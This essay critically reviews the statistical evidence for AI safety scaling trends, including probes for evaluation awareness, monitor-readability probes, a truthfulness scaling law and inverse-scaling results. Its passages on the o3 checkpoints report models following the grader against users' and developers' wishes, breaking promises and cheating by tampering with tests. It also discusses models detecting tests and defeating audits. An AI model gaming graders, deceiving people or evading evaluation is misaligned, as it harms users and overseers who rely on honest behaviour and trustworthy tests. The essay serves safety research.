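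Four studies illustrate the sample sizes behind these trends. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that models' awareness of being tested follows a power law in model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) retested that claim. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how well an observer can detect signs inside a model that it is about to make a mistake. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) fitted a law for benchmark scores, including truthfulness, to one model family and tested it on another.

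| Study | Models | Families | Sizes per family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues, main analysis | 10 named | 4 | 5, 2, 2, 1 |
| Manek | 11 | 3 | 6, 3, 2 |
| Carmichael, comparison across families | 17 | 6 | 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| Amin, the fitted law | 8 to fit, 3 to test | 2 | 8, 3 |

### Are larger models more aware of being tested?

Chaudhary and colleagues started with 203 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use. At each layer of a model, they subtracted the average internal activity for one kind of prompt from the average for the other. This gave them a direction, called a probe, along which the two kinds should differ. They then scored 400 new prompts by how far the model's activity pointed in that direction. They measured success by the AUROC (another name for the AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance. For each model, they kept the best layer and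 recorded how far its AUROC was from 0.5.

Chaudhary and colleagues report a clear power law across 15 models, which they say makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger ones. Their main analysis names only ten: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS model. The figure of 15 may include Qwen models that they left out of that analysis. They draw a smoothed trend line but give no exponent or confidence interval. A rising power law also can't continue for long on this measure, because the distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5. Scoring each model by its best layer slightly favours large models, since a model with 80 layers has more chances of a high score than one with 18.

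A bigger problem is that the researchers excluded the Qwen 2.5 family. They did so because its results looked anomalous and earlier work had found that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. Their appendix shows that awareness did not rise with size in Qwen. Dropping one family out of five because it behaves differently makes the trend in the other four look more general than it is.

Manek applied the same kind of probe, built from the same 203 pairs, to more model sizes per family and included Qwen. The slopes in the last column come from least-squares fits to the published values.

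| Family | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC | Slope per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 | −0.38 |

None of the three slopes is positive. A fit with a separate level for each family and one common slope gives a slope of −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.04. This doesn't support a rise, but it is also too uncertain to establish a fall, and the interval would be much wider if the fit let the slope vary between families. The dip in the middle of the Qwen series is probably more than noise, because the AUROC drops by 0.10 from 3 to 7 billion parameters, and with 400 prompts the difference between two of these AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.035.

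Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the test questions, by giving each model the first 60% of a question and comparing its continuation with the rest of the question. The overlap was low for every family, and Qwen did not stand out. This weakens the case for leaving Qwen out, although its training data may still have included broader text about AI testing.

The two studies used different generations of Gemma and Llama, so both results could be correct for the models tested. The studies also shared prompts, which makes them less independent than they look. Asking the models directly gave a different pattern again. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters classified 77% of the prompts correctly, while the version with 27 billion classified 51% correctly, about the same as guessing. It is fair to conclude that many models carry some information about whether they are being tested, but there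 is little support for the claim that this information grows predictably with size.

### When family seems to matter more than size

Carmichael's probe is designed to detect signs that a model is about to predict the next word badly, beyond what the model's confidence reveals. A monitor could use these signs to catch confident mistakes. Across the 17 models, the correlation between the probe's output and the model's errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.31 after controlling for confidence.

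Family membership accounted for 56.8% of the variance, but sorting 17 models into six groups at random would account for 31% (5/16) on average. Carmichael acknowledges that families with a single model inflate the share. A permutation test, which shuffles the family labels to see how often chance produces differences as large, gives p = 0.053, and leaving out GPT-2 raises this to 0.125. Carmichael calls the result significant whichever family one removes, but neither p-value meets the usual 5% standard, so the evidence that family matters here is only suggestive.

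Whether the effect of model size is statistically significant depends on whether repeated measurements of the same model are treated as independent. Carmichael trained seven probes on each of 17 models, from different random starting points, which gave 119 measurements. Treating all 119 as independent makes the effect highly significant (p about 0.001). Carmichael rightly prefers a regression that accounts for which measurements come from the same model, which gives a p-value of 0.285.

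A p-value of 0.285 doesn't rule out an effect of size. A regression on the published averages, with one shared slope and a separate level for each family, gives a fall of about 0.03 per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.04. Qwen 2.5 showed no trend over a 64-fold range of sizes and GPT-2 was almost perfectly flat, but Llama fell from 0.286 at 1 billion parameters to 0.091 at 3 billion. Those Llama models also differ in architecture and in how Meta used distillation, so size may not explain the drop.

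Pythia should give a cleaner answer because its developers trained every size with nearly the same recipe. The correlation was 0.382 at 160 million parameters, 0.105 at 410 million, 0.246 at 1 billion and 0.106 at 1.4 billion. A team that tested only the first two models would report that larger models become unreadable, while a team that tested only the middle two would report that readability more than doubles. The models with low values all have 24 layers and 16 attention heads (units that relate words to one another), and Carmichael attributes the low correlations to this design. That is plausible, but no other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data can't show whether the layers or the heads are responsible. Many pairs of models also share some feature that one could identify after the fact. Adding a second version of the 1.4-billion model, trained on text with duplicates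 removed, lowers the p-value from 0.036 to 0.012, but this version is too similar to the original to deserve that much weight.

### A law from Pythia, tested on Llama

Amin compared scores on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Neither benchmark detects lying in the ordinary sense, since a model can repeat a misconception without intending to deceive. Across eight Pythia models, HellaSwag scores rose as TruthfulQA scores fell, with a correlation of −0.989. Amin argues that every model family has a critical size, below which truthfulness falls as reasoning improves and above which both improve together.

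The correlation is less surprising than it looks, because any two scores that change steadily with size will be strongly correlated across a single family, and all eight Pythia sizes belong to one family. The evidence for a reversal within Pythia is also weak. Amin estimates the critical size at 3.5 billion parameters, but the 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends past the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion.

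Other families have critical sizes from 0.12 billion (OPT) to 7 billion (Falcon), a 60-fold range, and the Phi and Qwen3 models show no conflict at any tested size. Amin takes this as evidence that developers can remove the conflict by choosing better data or wider models. That may be true, but a theory that allows each family its own critical size, or none, makes few predictions about a new family. Small changes between neighbouring sizes can also easily have the wrong sign by chance, because TruthfulQA has 817 questions and a score of 30% therefore has a standard error of 1.6 points.

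The fitted law offers a sharper test. It is a set of differential equations, one for each of five benchmarks:

dBᵢ/d(log₁₀ N) = Σ cᵢⱼ Bⱼ + Σ dᵢⱼₖ Bⱼ Bₖ

Here N is the number of parameters and the B's are the five scores. Each score's rate of change depends on the current values of the others. A fitting procedure tries many possible terms and keeps four to six per equation, so it fits 20 to 30 coefficients to 40 Pythia scores. The equations reproduce those scores with an average error of 2.6%. For three Llama-2 models, the average error is 5.6%, compared with 10.2% for the best polynomial.

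Testing on another developer's models is good practice, and most such studies don't do it. Still, three sizes of Llama-2 provide only one test of whether the law carries over to a new family. The equations describe only changes, so they need a starting score. If that was Llama-2-7B's own score, only two of the three models' scores were predicted. It is also not entirely clear which models were used to fit the law. Amin's main text describes a law discovered from Pythia alone, but the caption for the truthfulness forecast lists both Pythia and Llama-1, the direct predecessor of Llama-2.

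Amin used OLMo's own scores to set the predicted boundary between conflict and cooperation, so OLMo had to fall exactly on it and is not the independent confirmation Amin presents it as. Between OLMo's 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, the HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points and the TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1%.

### Checkpoints of a single training run

Comparing checkpoints of one model removes the differences between developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 by reinforcement learning, without safety training, to test whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) would reward, even against the wishes of users or developers.

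They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The difference in how often the two copies used a style measures how much the grader's supposed preference influences the model. With three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, they fine-tuned 36 copies per checkpoint, or 144 in all.

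The grader's average influence across 14 coding evaluations rose during training, while comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little. Those comparisons serve as a control, because a general increase in the model's willingness to believe documents would have affected them too. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the evidence for a rise was mixed. An experiment on honesty used only an early and a late checkpoint. The late checkpoint broke an explicit promise in 87% of trials if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second honesty test gave a similar result.

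Højmark and colleagues put the probability that the average influence rose at 1.000, after rounding. This is strong evidence about these checkpoints, but it reflects uncertainty from sampling the models' answers, not how often another training run would show a rise. The researchers list the single run as a limitation, though they expect it to be indicative of others.

Carmichael's Pythia checkpoints show why one training run can mislead. The models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters were trained on the same text. In both, the internal signal started at about 0.3 and fell below 0.15 about a ninth of the way through training. It then recovered to 0.246 in the smaller model, but in the larger one it recovered only briefly and ended at 0.106. Neither model's final value could have been predicted from the other's run or from its own low point.

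Generalising the o3 result would take several kinds of repetition:

- Runs with the same recipe and different random seeds would show how much of the rise was chance.
- Runs with different tasks and graders would show whether the rise depends on flaws in how OpenAI scored its models.
- Runs at other companies would show whether it is common in the industry.

Even if ten independent runs all showed a rise, up to 26% of similar runs could still fail to show one, at 95% confidence. If the only evidence were a single run that showed a rise, that upper limit would be 95%.

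Højmark and colleagues also have some evidence from two other models, which the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that they could pass by tampering with the tests. For one of three coding styles, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Both changes are in the same direction as in the o3 run, but the first is about four times as large as the second. Since these models learned to cheat, they are better evidence about training that rewards cheating than about reinforcement learning in general.

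### Trends that reversed at larger scale

In 2022 researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, models had to repeat a sentence with a typing error. Small models usually copied the error, while larger ones more often corrected it. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions. The researchers tested models from several developers, spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute, and held back some private models so that nobody could tailor a task to one developer's models. Most of the declines held in the majority of model series.

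In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. They tentatively suggest that each task contains an easier, distracting task. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and large models can do the intended one.

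The contest relied less on a single model family than most safety studies do, but the extrapolation still failed. Finding the same trend in several developers' models does little to rule out a change in that trend in models larger than any of those tested. The reversal rests on narrower evidence than the original declines, because it comes from four sizes of one model family, PaLM. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as it did on a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input.

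Later work suggests that such declines often depend on how researchers prompt the models. Wei and colleagues found that adding one worked example to the prompt turned all four remaining declines into flat or U-shaped curves. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and attributes this to prompting rather than a lack of ability. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports new tests of nine of the prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, in which accuracy mostly stayed flat or improved as the models reasoned for longer. This is encouraging, but the tests varied the length of reasoning, so they can't establish what happens as models grow.

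*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, using four families of models that handle images and text. Total scores mostly rose with size, but the researchers found 375 cases in which a larger model did worse on a subtask than a smaller one in the same family. These cases covered 171 combinations of family and subtask, and in 87% of them scores changed direction as size increased instead of falling steadily. The cases overlap a good deal. More than half come from InternVL, whose eight models form 28 pairs, so one weak model can produce up to seven cases on the same subtask. Some cases could also be due to chance, since a net difference of five questions is only 0.45 percentage points on the largest subtask.

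### Safety scores that track capability

If a safety score mostly measures general capability, a rise with model size is expected and reveals little about safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested for this across dozens of chat models and safety benchmarks, and found that scores on many of the benchmarks correlate highly with capability. The paper warns that developers could then present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. It adds that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

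These correlations have the same weakness as a fitted slope. A company that can afford to train a very capable model can also afford more safety training, which produces a correlation across companies even if capability doesn't improve safety within any one family. The precision of the correlations is also uncertain because related models provide less information than independent ones. A correlation of 0.8 among 30 independent models has a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.90, but if the 30 models are related and provide only as much information as eight independent ones, the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.96. Recalculating the correlation within families would address both concerns.

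In Amin's data, the trend depends on which models are included. TruthfulQA scores fell as HellaSwag scores rose in Pythia, but the correlation between the two was above 0.78 in larger models from several families. Amin reports that the correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.82 after subtracting each family's average, which tests the trend within families. But Amin had selected the models for this calculation partly because both scores rose together from one size to the next in their families, so a positive result was almost guaranteed.

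Some safety-relevant properties don't follow capability. Of Carmichael's two Pythia models, the one with 1.4 billion parameters was better at predicting text but much harder to read. Trends in safety scores that track capability are probably more dependable, because capability trends are more dependable, but they add the least to what capability scores already show. When a safety property is separate from capability, there is less reason to expect a smooth trend.

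### Acting on weak trends

Waiting for better evidence can be risky. Few organisations can repeat a training run like o3's, and the models that prompted the concern will be obsolete by the time ten comparable runs exist. Højmark and colleagues argue for auditing models throughout training now, partly because they expect more capable models to detect the methods that currently work and so defeat them.

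Such a proposal is worthwhile if p · s · H > c, where p is the probability that the problem is real, H is the harm it would do, s is the share of that harm the action would prevent, and c is the action's cost. If the harm is 100 units, an audit that costs 1 unit and prevents half of it is worthwhile when p is above 2%. Someone who already put the probability at 10% should run the audit whether or not a four-checkpoint trend raises it to 30%. A delay in release that costs 20 units and prevents the same harm is worthwhile only when p is above 40%, so the quality of the trend matters much more for that decision.

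The case against acting on a trend is strongest when a mistaken trend would send effort to the wrong place. Chaudhary and colleagues propose evaluation strategies that account for model size. An evaluator who followed their power law might disguise tests more carefully for large models than for small ones. That would be the wrong way round for the Gemma 2 models, because the smallest was the best at telling tests from real use when asked.

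Weak trends can also seem better supported as other researchers cite them. In a blog post on the o3 study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues cite the 2025 power law as one of three sources for their claim that models' awareness of their situation is rising. From this and the growth of reinforcement learning, they conclude that reward-seeking will probably increase. They may well be right, since the other two sources don't depend on the power law. But their forecast isn't further evidence for the power law, because it relies partly on the same ten models.

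A weak trend is a better reason to add a safeguard than to remove one. If a company audits its checkpoints because of the o3 result, and that result turns out to be specific to one run, the company has lost some time and computing power. But if it skips honesty tests on its large models because truthfulness is supposed to improve above a critical size, it might not discover that the trend doesn't hold for them until after release.
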